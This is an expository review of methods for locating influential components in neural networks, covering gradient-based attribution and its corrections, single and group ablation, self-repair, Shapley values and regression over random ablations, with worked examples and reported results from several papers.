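Transformers multiply activations together, which makes gradient-based estimates of a component's influence too large. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example. An activation of 3 feeds two branches, which multiply it by 4 and 5, and the network multiplies the results to get 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the activation to zero lowers the output from 180 to 0. The gradient is 120, so gradient times activation gives 360, twice the true effect.

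Attention causes the opposite error. A head gives each position j a raw score uⱼ, and softmax turns these scores into weights sⱼ that sum to 1. If gⱼ is the slope of the output with respect to sⱼ, then

∂f/∂uⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

When the positions that share most of the weight carry the same information, their g values are equal and the slope is close to zero. For example, a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0 outputs 1. Suppressing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other and the output stays at 1, but suppressing both lowers it to 0. Units a and b in the example network behave the same way.

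Edin and colleagues respond with GIM, a method that changes the backward pass. GIM halves the gradients at multiplications and treats the scaling factor in normalisation steps as a constant. It also recomputes softmax with the weight spread over more positions, which approximates switching off several positions together. They report that GIM finds better circuits than earlier methods. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that on 12 of 13 tasks, GIM predicted the effect of patching a single head less accurately than ordinary attribution patching did. The results are compatible because GIM estimates joint effects, while Zhang and Wang measured the effect of each head separately.

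Zhang and Wang's own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, which describes a function near a point by its slope, its curvature and so on:

score ≈ (y − y′) × ∂f/∂y − ½ (y − y′)² × ∂²f/∂y²

For a component with many numbers, the matrix of second derivatives replaces ∂²f/∂y². In the multiplication example, the extra term is −180, which corrects the estimate from 360 to 180. The curvature has to be calculated for the whole network downstream of the component. Using only the curvature of a neuron's own activation function produced errors above 750%, which was worse than using no correction.

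Zhang and Wang divide large changes in activation into steps and correct each step. They measure the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, "John and Mary" | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, "John and Mary" | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
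| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, "John and Mary" | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Errors of this size change how components rank. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th. The correction moved the head up to 12th, but on factual questions the estimates stayed poor even after five steps.

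The correction also assumes a smooth curve. In the example network with b at 0.5, the second derivative for a is zero, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 0. Five steps give an estimate of 0.8, while the true effect is 1.

The computation required is a more serious objection. By Zhang and Wang's count, correcting one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching that head and measuring the result takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. Direct measurement is therefore better for a short list of suspect heads.

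Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use direct measurements to correct gradient estimates. On a single prompt, they patch a small sample of neurons drawn evenly from high to low estimates, then shift every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. They use the rest of their 256 measurements per layer on the neurons with the largest estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates for the same running time. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover about 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%.

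The even sample matters, because when the median error came from the largest estimates instead, the shift made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Reusing corrections from one set of prompts on another is riskier. It lowered the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% in one model on the "John and Mary" task.

### Gradient estimates against other methods

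*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of finding circuits in four language models. Most of these methods score the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. The benchmark keeps the top-scoring connections, patches the others from a matched input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer remains. It repeats this for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and reports the average distance from the full model's behaviour, where zero is a perfect score.

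| Method | GPT-2 small, "John and Mary" | Qwen2.5 0.5B, "John and Mary" | Qwen2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Patching each connection and measuring | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Attribution patching, slopes averaged over 5 steps from one input to the other | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Attribution patching, slopes averaged over 5 steps in each layer | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
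| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

A learned mask is made by training a switch for each connection, with the aim of preserving the model's behaviour using as few connections as possible. Gradient estimates did at least as well as the learned mask in these three columns, except that ordinary attribution patching did worse in one. Averaging slopes, the idea behind integrated gradients, helped most on Qwen's "John and Mary" task. But on the hardest science questions with Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the distance from 0.18 to 0.22 or 0.37, depending on the path.

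Surprisingly, exact patching performed worse than an approximation of it. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for exact patching because it was slow, and they note that effects measured one connection at a time may not predict the effect of removing many at once. In a small model with a known circuit, exact patching ranked connections worse than random scores did, so these results are a poor guide to exact patching in general.

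The poor results for whole components are discouraging for anyone who plans to switch off heads or layers, but they are partly due to how the benchmark measures circuit size. Keeping one component counts as keeping all its outgoing connections, so circuits made of whole components cannot be as small as those made of individual connections.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight more methods that three teams submitted to a shared task later in 2025. One team found that some connections had positive scores on some samples of a task's data and negative scores on others, so its method dropped them, among other changes. The method matched or beat the best gradient baseline in four of nine settings and came within 0.03 of it in four more. It did much worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama, scoring 0.45 where ordinary attribution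 patching had scored 0.09 (lower is better). Another team averaged the scores of four methods and reached 0.04 on multiple-choice questions with Qwen. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests RelP, which replaces gradients with a rule for passing shares of the output backwards, and reports that it works well both for connections between large components and for finer units.

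### Scoring components without a matched input

Attribution patching usually needs a matched input, which may be hard to construct for an ordinary error. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, LTP, that needs no matched input. LTP starts from the vector of weights that the last layer uses to compute the correct word's logit, and carries it backwards through the layers using linear approximations for attention and for the neurons. A component's score is the product of its output and the vector that reaches it, so LTP amounts to gradient times activation with modified slopes. The method takes one forward and one backward pass.

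Jantsch and colleagues ranked all the heads and neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then either zeroed the top-ranked ones or kept only those. Their combined score is high when the correct word's probability falls sharply with the top-ranked components zeroed and stays high with only those kept. On factual sentences, LTP scored 123.5, attribution patching 81.4 and random ranking 7.8. The score can exceed 100 because removing opposing components raises the probability above its normal level. On the "John and Mary" task, LTP scored 86.9 and attribution patching 84.4.

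A ranking of only attention heads, by the size of their activation, scored about 93 on both tasks and beat LTP on names. Part of this success may come from keeping attention intact rather than from the activation measure, since a ranking of neurons by activation scored about 27.

LTP also agreed fairly well with exact patching. Over 1,024 heads and 200 sentences, the correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 70% of their top 20 heads. On reading-comprehension questions, LTP took 129 seconds and exact patching took 5,371, although attribution patching has the same speed advantage. Because LTP scores a single logit, it misses components that work by lowering rival words, such as the two heads in GPT-2 that push against the right name. This is a drawback when repairing a confusion between two classes.

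Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) use no gradients at all. They studied a classifier built on DeBERTa, a 12-layer transformer, that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to override a language model's instructions. Their influence score for a head is

Δ × C × α

Here Δ is the head's output multiplied by the difference between the two classes' final weights, C is the head's share of its layer's output, and α is the layer's share of the total from all attention layers. Δ would equal gradient times activation for the difference between the logits if later layers and normalisation had no effect. They do have an effect, so Δ leaves out everything a head contributes through later layers.

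Bouger and colleagues scored the heads on 30,000 prompts, about a third of them attacks. One head in the last layer had an average positive score of 0.13 on false alarms and 0.03 on attacks the classifier caught, so it is a natural candidate for repair. To check the scores, they switched off the six heads that scored highest on caught attacks and, separately, the six that scored highest on harmless prompts the classifier had passed. They measured the fall in F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct.

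| Heads ranked by | Fall in F1, top heads for caught attacks | Fall in F1, top heads for passed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Δ × C × α | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| Δ alone | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| C alone | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The full score identified the more damaging heads in one group, and Δ alone did so in the other. Even the fall of 0.014 is small. The classifier missed 257 more attacks out of roughly 10,000 and correctly passed 50 more harmless prompts. Bouger and colleagues suggest that other heads compensated. But the comparison included no randomly chosen heads, so it is equally possible that these six mattered little more than any others.

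## Switching components off one at a time and in groups

Bouger and colleagues switched off six high-scoring heads, which did little damage. Other heads may have compensated, or the six may have mattered little, and the test could not show which. The same ambiguity arises whenever switching off one or a few components changes little.

### What a single ablation can miss

Ablating or patching a single component takes two runs of the network on the same input, one normal and one with the component's value replaced. The difference between the two outputs is the exact effect of the replacement, whereas a gradient only estimates it. Part of that effect may occur because later layers receive a value unlike those that occurred in training.

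The score from switching off a single component holds only while every other component is on. On Input 1 of the example network, where f = 2·min(1, a + b) − 3c = −1, zeroing a or b alone changes nothing, but zeroing both lowers f by 2. Removing every component with a score of zero would therefore remove both a and b and lower f to −3.

The effects of switching components off one at a time can also add up to more than the effect of switching them off together. In Edin and colleagues' multiplication example, two branches output 12 and 15, and the network multiplies them to get 180. Zeroing either branch or both lowers the output by 180, so the two individual effects add up to 360.

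Patching in both directions can expose such interactions without any group tests. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that

effect of breaking a good run = effect of restoring a bad run + interaction

Copying a's value from Input 2 into Input 1 changes nothing, while copying its value from Input 1 into Input 2 raises f by 2. The interaction is therefore −2. A negative interaction means the rest of the network can partly replace the component on the normal input. A positive interaction means the component has more effect when the rest of the network is running normally.

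Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effects of restoring and breaking each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on the "John and Mary" task, patching from sentences in which no name was repeated. Restoring one head that copies the right name to the output raised the difference between the names' logits by 2.58, the largest effect of any head. Breaking the same head lowered the difference by only 0.29, which ranked 12th among the heads.

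Restoring can miss components too. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name all ranked in the top 26 by breaking, but only one did by restoring, because the other eight have little effect unless other heads are working normally. The two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task where the paired sentences differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the "John and Mary" task, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

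### Compensation in language models

In the example network, a and b do the same job at the same time. Later components in a language model can also compensate for an ablation by changing their output, which researchers call self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated each layer by patching in its output from other prompts. Before and after each ablation, they recorded every layer's direct contribution, meaning what its output adds to the predicted word's logit with the other layers' outputs held fixed. When they ablated attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of this came from a later attention layer that added more to the logit, and the rest came from late MLP layers, which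 normally lower the logit but now lowered it less.

This model showed self-repair even though it was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training. Dropout had been one earlier guess at the cause of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues warn that a component with a small ablation effect may still be important, and suggest that important components may be more robust to ablation than others.

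In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads in several model families on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found this compensation for many later-layer heads. The amount varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the loss, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

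Some of this compensation comes from the final normalisation step, which divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this alone restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. They argue that partial compensation does limited harm to a ranking, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stay near the top even with reduced scores. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

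On the "John and Mary" task, compensation is strong enough to hide the importance of the main components. GPT-2 small has three heads that copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) ablated all three, and the difference between the names' logits fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The combined direct contribution of eight other heads, which earlier research had labelled backups, rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the three heads together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

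*Copy Suppression* (2023) measures each head's share of such a recovery by dividing the change in that head's contribution by the total change over all later components. If one backup head's contribution rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the total rises by 1.2, its share is 25%.

Redundancy can be just as strong in very small networks. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained ten four-layer transformers to sort numbers, then selected components that had large weight gradients but ranked low when ablated one at a time. Ablating one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one network, the single ablations slightly raised accuracy on average, but the joint ablation cut it from 73% to zero.

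Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the single results predict, but 14 is the ratio of the joint drop to the average single drop, not to the sum of the single drops. The ten networks had 35 such heads in total. If the joint ablations covered only those heads, the single drops would sum to about 11 points per network, and the joint drop would be about four times that sum.

### Finding the components that compensate

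Gong and colleagues look for backups by switching off the main components. They measure the size of each remaining component's effect with the main components on and again with them off, then rank the remaining components by the increase. In the example network, switching off a raises the size of b's effect from 0 to 2, which identifies b as the backup. The size of c's effect is 3 either way, so c scores zero on this measure despite its importance.

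They also prove that no score based only on a component's normal activation, slope and single-ablation effect can always find a backup. On Input 1, the backup unit b has an activation of 1, and its slope and single-ablation effect are both zero. A unit with an activation of 1 and no connection to the output would have the same three values, so any such score would be equal for both units.

In GPT-2 small, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time under this method, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, instead of the three main heads, the method's figure fell to 40%, so it does not just pick heads that matter in any damaged network. They also removed the three main heads and held the method's top eight choices at their normal outputs to stop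 them compensating. Holding those eight lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads.

Evidence from other behaviours is much weaker. The ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 tests involving four kinds of head, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12. Even the labels on the "John and Mary" task are open to doubt. Using a different ablation, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight heads labelled as backups had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were on.

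Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. In their models of true and false statements, they varied the dose λ applied to the one or two neurons that carried over half of each model's verdict. A component that switches on should contribute a constant amount until the dose passes some threshold. They found a straight line instead:

contribution = own + γλ

Here own is the component's contribution when the dose λ is 0, and γ is a fixed slope. With own = 1 and γ = −2, a component contributes −1 in the normal model (λ = 1), +1 when the ablation removes the signal (λ = 0), and +3 after a full swap (λ = −1). The component looks like a backup, although its connection to the ablated neuron has not changed.

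Of the 81 later components that the ablated neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence against a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might fit just as well. The components they chose, whose weights relate to words such as "true" and "false", may not be typical.

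Under both accounts, a single ablation measures the component's own contribution combined with the response of later components. Under the straight-line account, compensation also grows as the dose falls, so ablation methods that give different doses can produce different amounts of compensation for the same component.

### Shapley values

A more general approach is to average a component's effect over many states of the rest of the network. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a reward among players in a game, does this with a particular set of weights. For a network with n components, let V(S) be its output or performance when only the components in the set S are on. The Shapley value of component i is

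φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S and i) − V(S)] / (number of sets of that size without i)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. It equals the average change in f when i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the components one at a time. The example network's output is zero with every unit off. On Input 1, the six orders give the following changes in f.

| Order of adding | a adds | b adds | c adds |
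|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| a, c, b | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| c, a, b | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 2 | −3 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Whichever of a and b comes first adds 2, and the other then adds nothing, so each adds 1 on average over all orders. The formula gives the same answer. Unit a adds 2 to the empty set, 0 to {b}, 2 to {c} and 0 to {b, c}, so its value is ⅓ × (2 + (0 + 2)/2 + 0) = 1. The three units' values sum to −1, which equals f.

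Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this idea to whole image classifiers. They justify it by three axioms:

- Zero contribution: a component that never changes the performance of any set has a value of zero.
- Symmetry: two components that always add the same amount to the same set have the same value.
- Additivity: if the performance measure is the sum of two others, a component's value is the sum of its values for those two.

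Only the Shapley value satisfies all three properties and also divides the network's total performance among its components. Because of additivity, hospitals that cannot share patient data could each compute values on their own cases and add them up.

Although the Shapley value satisfies the axioms, it may not predict the effect of switching off a single unit. Unit a has a value of 1, but zeroing it alone changes nothing. Direct measurement is a better way to find the effect of switching off exactly one filter. Shapley values are more useful for listing filters that may have to be switched off together.

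Switching off every possible set of filters takes too much computation in a large network. Inception-v3, the larger of the two networks that Ghorbani and Zou studied, has 17,216 filters before its final layer.

### Ghorbani and Zou's algorithm

Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values by sampling. They switch a filter off by replacing its output with its average output over a set of images.

1. Put all the filters in a random order and measure the network's accuracy on a random batch of 128 images.
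2. Switch the filters off one by one in that order, measuring accuracy after each. The drop when a filter goes off is one sample of its contribution.
3. Stop measuring once accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, and record a contribution of zero for all the filters that remain.
4. Update each sampled filter's average contribution and the confidence bounds around it.
5. Find the filters whose bounds still include the 100th-largest average, and sample only those in the next random order. Finish when there are none left.

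Step 3 saves most of the computation. Switching off about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random ruins its accuracy, so the program can skip the other 90% or so of each order. The estimates therefore come almost entirely from networks with at least 90% of their filters on, and would not reflect redundancy that shows up only when more filters are off.

The bounds in step 4 come from a standard inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in a filter's average after t samples is at most

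√(2 ln(2/δ) × variance / t) + 7R ln(2/δ) / (3(t − 1))

where R is the range of possible contributions. Filters with steady contributions therefore need fewer samples. Suppose the 100th-largest average is 0.002. A filter with bounds of 0.004 and 0.006 is safely in the top 100, and one with bounds of 0 and 0.001 is safely out. A filter with bounds of 0.001 and 0.003 needs more samples.

On SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, this rule needed 8.7% as many samples as sampling every filter equally, and the values from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.988. Applying the rule to Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines. Conductance, the gradient-based score that follows a path from a blank image to the real one, took 19 hours on the same machines.

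### Results on Inception-v3

Switching off the ten filters with the highest values cut Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet from 74% to 38%. Switching off the top 20 cut it to 8%, and with the top 30 off, the network did no better than guessing. Switching off 20 random filters made no difference. When filters were chosen by conductance instead, it took about twice as many to do the same damage.

Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for a single class. They used recall for that class as the performance measure and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. In each of four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced recall more than removing filters chosen by single ablation or by the size of their weights or activations. Accuracy over all classes hardly changed.

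They compared the method with conductance on carousels.

| Filters switched off | Carousel accuracy, chosen by Shapley value | Carousel accuracy, chosen by conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 20% | 64% |
| Top 20 | 8% | 40% |

The test used 25 images, so 20% and 64% are 5 and 16 carousels. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, but it comes from one class. The experiments also favor Shapley values because they switch off filters in groups, and Shapley values are designed to capture group effects. The results support using the values to choose a group of filters to remove, and Ghorbani and Zou went on to use them for repairs. But the results provide little evidence of how well the values rank filters for removal one at a time.

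### Testing whole groups

Ablating a candidate group together measures its effect exactly, however its components interact, but the result still depends on which components outside the group stay on. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's known circuit for the "John and Mary" task, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit help when the circuit is on, since ablating them alone lowers the difference by 1.44. When the circuit is off, they push towards the wrong name, and ablating them raises the difference by about 1.1.

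Joint tests can also guide the choice of group. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen looked for heads that respond to the amount of evidence in a prompt to Pythia-410M, a small language model. Each prompt contained 200 symbols, either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse. They measured how much swapping the counts shifted the model's preference between two answer words, neither of which was correct.

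Li and colleagues score each head by how much its direct contribution to that preference changes with the counts. They use the scores to shortlist 192 of the 384 heads, test those individually, and keep 48. Because they do not assume that the scores add up to the effect of intervening on several heads at once, they then build a set one head at a time, testing each candidate together with the heads already chosen. They test both by zeroing the whole set and by patching it in each direction, and at each step they add the head that gives the best joint result.

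Ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads, chosen separately for each of four symbol orderings, accounted for 65.5% to 91.6% of the effect. Random sets with the same number of heads in each layer accounted for 2% to 7%. Across 500 other sets for each ordering, the summed scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the effect of ablating the heads together. Sums are therefore a fair way to make a shortlist, but the correlation does not limit the error for any one set. In tests on small pools of heads, adding a head made the joint result worse in 17% to 31% of cases.

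The chosen heads also had some effect when the model read ordinary language. Li and colleagues gave the model 16 short reports, such as "the item is open", and asked whether more of them supported one state than the other. It answered 77% of these questions correctly. Ablating eight heads chosen using only symbols, with "yes" and "no" as the answer words, lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating eight random heads lowered it by 0.8 points, and ablating eight heads chosen using the reports themselves lowered it by 15.2. The experiment cannot show whether the symbol-chosen heads weigh evidence or merely help to write "yes" or "no".

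Scoring every interaction explicitly is feasible only for modest numbers of units. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports that one earlier framework stopped being practical at about 20 input features, while a later algorithm, SPEX, reached about 1,000. For some purposes the interactions may not be worth scoring. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for the heads that Llama 3.1 8B uses for arithmetic word problems by ablating random groups of heads and estimating a separate effect for each head, ignoring interactions. This method picked its top five heads after 300 evaluations covering all 1,024 heads, and ProxySPEX, which does model interactions, picked five after 500 evaluations. Zeroing either set did about the same damage. The comparison put ProxySPEX at a disadvantage, because it searched only 96 heads and had a tenth of the evaluations that its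 developers had used in similar experiments.

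## Fitting a linear model to many random ablations

The search for arithmetic heads in Llama 3.1 8B estimated each head's individual effect by switching off random groups of heads. Shah and colleagues had earlier done the same for tens of thousands of filters and weight rows, with a method called component attribution via regression (COAR). COAR estimates a component's average effect when a random share of the other components is also switched off, whereas switching off one component alone measures its effect in an otherwise intact network.

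### How COAR works

The method scores the components for one input at a time, such as a single photograph.

1. Draw a random set containing a fixed share of the components, such as 5%.
2. Ablate that set, run the network on the photograph, and record the margin.
3. Repeat the first two steps many times with new sets.
4. Fit a linear regression to the results and read off the coefficients.

Let xᵢ be 1 if component i is on and 0 if it is ablated. For a network with n components, the linear model is

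predicted margin = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the regression chooses b and the scores w₁ to wₙ that minimise

Σ (predicted margin − measured margin)²

where the sum runs over all the ablations. To predict the effect of switching off any set of components, an investigator adds up their scores, and the model predicts that the margin will fall by that amount.

Shah and colleagues zeroed weights in three image classifiers. Each run is one forward pass and needs no gradients.

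| Network | Components | Ablated in each run | Runs per image | Runs per component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 2,306 | 10%, about 231 | 50,000 | 22 |
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 22,720 | 5%, or 1,136 | 100,000 | 4.4 |
| Vision transformer on ImageNet | 82,944 | 5%, about 4,147 | 200,000 | 2.4 |

For one image, COAR took 22 times as many runs as single ablation would in the smallest network, but only 2.4 times as many in the largest. Scoring all 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 takes 500 million forward passes. Scoring the images together is more efficient than scoring them one by one, because an ablated network can process many images in one batch.

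### Testing the scores on new ablations

To check the scores, Shah and colleagues drew new random sets, predicted the margin with each set ablated, and then measured it. They calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured margins for each image and averaged it over the test images. They ran the same test on scores from single ablation, a gradient estimate of single ablation, conductance and internal influence.

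With 5% of ResNet-50's filters ablated, COAR's average correlation was 0.65. Single ablation came second with 0.34.

For an image with a correlation of 0.65, the predictions account for 0.65² = 42% of the variance in the margin across ablations. A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only 12%. Some of COAR's unexplained variance comes from interactions between filters, which a sum of separate scores cannot represent. Some probably comes from errors in the scores, since the regression had only 4.4 runs per score. Correlation also doesn't measure constant error. If every predicted margin were 2 too high, the correlation would be the same, but some of the network's wrong predictions would appear to be right.

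The test favors COAR because its regression is fitted to random 5% ablations and then predicts more of them. Single ablation measures each filter's effect with the other 22,719 switched on, so it has to add up 1,136 separate effects to predict what happens when those filters are switched off together. If the test switched off one filter at a time, single ablation would be exact and COAR could at best equal it. This matters for repair, because Shah and colleagues corrected the model's label for one photograph by switching off only three filters. Repairs also target filters with extreme scores, and predictions that are good on average for random sets may be poor for selected ones.

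Accuracy fell slowly as the share of filters ablated in the test rose above the share used in the fit. In ResNet-18, where the fit used 10% ablations, the correlation was 0.74 for new 10% ablations, 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. In ResNet-50, Shah and colleagues fitted one set of scores to 5% ablations and another to 10% ablations. The 5% scores were better at predicting the effects of small ablations, and the 10% scores were better for large ones.

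Fewer runs may be enough. Using a fifth as many runs lowered the correlation on CIFAR-10 from 0.70 to 0.65. COAR still beat single ablation with a tenth of its original runs on CIFAR-10 and with a fifth on ImageNet. Those 20,000 ImageNet runs are fewer than the 22,720 scores to estimate and slightly fewer than the runs single ablation needs.

### The ablated share and redundant components

The share of components ablated affects the scores, as the example network shows. On Input 1, a, b and c are all 1 when on, and f = 2·min(1, a + b) − 3c. Suppose each run keeps each unit on with probability p, independently of the others. With enough runs, a unit's coefficient is the average output when it is on minus the average output when it is off.

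When a is on, the first term of f is always 2. When a is off, the term is 2 if b is on and 0 if b is off, so it averages 2p. The coefficient of a is therefore 2 − 2p = 2(1 − p), and b has the same coefficient by symmetry. Unit c does not interact with the others, so its coefficient is −3 whatever the value of p.

| Probability of staying on | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c | Predicted fall in f, a off | Predicted fall in f, a and b off |
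|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 | −3 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| True effect | | | | 0 | 2 |

The share of components ablated determines how much credit redundant components receive. When ablations are rare, b is nearly always on to compensate for the loss of a, and both units score close to zero, as they do under single ablation. When ablations are common, a is often the only one of the two left on, and its score rises. No value of p gives correct predictions for both removing a alone and removing a and b together, because the linear model uses the same score for a in both cases.

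The correlation test can miss this problem. At p = 0.9, the linear model's predictions have a correlation of 0.98 with the true outputs, mainly because c causes most of the variation. The model predicts that removing both a and b would lower f by 0.4, when it would actually lower f by 2. This mistake adds little to the regression's total error because a and b are off together in only 1% of runs.

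*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) treats the general case, in which players join a coalition independently with fixed probabilities. In the best linear approximation, each player's coefficient is its weighted Banzhaf index, the average effect of adding that player to a random coalition of the others. If all players join with the same probability p, averaging this index over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, which is 1 for unit a. COAR draws sets of a fixed size instead of switching components independently, but the difference is negligible in a network with thousands of components.

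An investigator could therefore choose a share close to the size of the planned repair, or repeat the regression with two shares and look for components whose scores change. The share also can't be too large. Ablating 15% of the filters greatly reduced the ResNets' accuracy, though not the vision transformer's, and scores from a network that barely works may be of little use for understanding the original. Shah and colleagues chose their shares partly to avoid this. Halving activations in ResNet-18, instead of zeroing them, preserved more of the network's behaviour, and for most shares between 1% and 40%, the resulting scores had a correlation above 0.75 with the effects of new halvings.

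### Language models and other networks

Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two language models, ablating 2.5% of the components in each run. For GPT-2, they used short children's stories and measured the margin of the correct next word, averaged over each story. For Phi-2, they used yes-or-no questions about a passage. The table gives the average correlation on new ablations.

| Model | Components | Examples | Runs per example | 1% ablated | 2.5% ablated | 5% ablated |
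|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 500 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The higher figures for GPT-2 may be partly due to the averaging, which smooths out irregular effects on single words. Phi-2 also had fewer runs per component, and its components were coarser. Shah and colleagues give no results for competing methods on either model, so it is unclear from these figures how much COAR improves on single ablation in language models.

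Image networks gave similar correlations on other tasks. For the chest X-ray classifier, the correlation was 0.7 with 5% of filters ablated and 0.6 with 10%. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.65 for a small vision transformer and 0.85 for a network with a single fully connected layer. The method does not depend on clean images, since the correlations were between about 0.6 and 0.8 for deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs.

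### Attention heads in vision-language models

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) adapted COAR to models that answer questions about images. They asked ten models, with 1 to 13 billion weights, to name the main object in a photograph in one word. For each model, they used 200 photographs whose main object it had named correctly. They ablated a head by replacing the image information available to it with an average over 100 photographs, and left its access to the text unchanged.

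Ablating one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. The researchers then ablated 75% of the heads at random, 10,000 times per photograph, and fitted a linear model to 80% of the results. On the other 20%, the linear model explained on average more than 77% of the variance for each of the ten models, with a correlation above 0.88. A linear model can therefore describe the effects of heavy ablation well, at least for a simple task and large components.

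To check the ranking, Kim and colleagues measured the logit on a scale from 0% (every head ablated) to 100% (the intact model). They started with every head ablated, switched heads back on from the highest score down, and counted how many it took to bring the logit above 80%. They also ablated heads from the intact model in the same order and counted how many it took to push the logit below 20%. In both tests, ranking by regression score took fewer heads than ranking by single ablation, by attention to the image, or at random.

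The second test needed many more heads than the first, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Redundancy would produce this pattern, as with units a and b, where either one is enough, so removing their effect means ablating both. Removing a behaviour may therefore require ablating far more heads than the behaviour needs.

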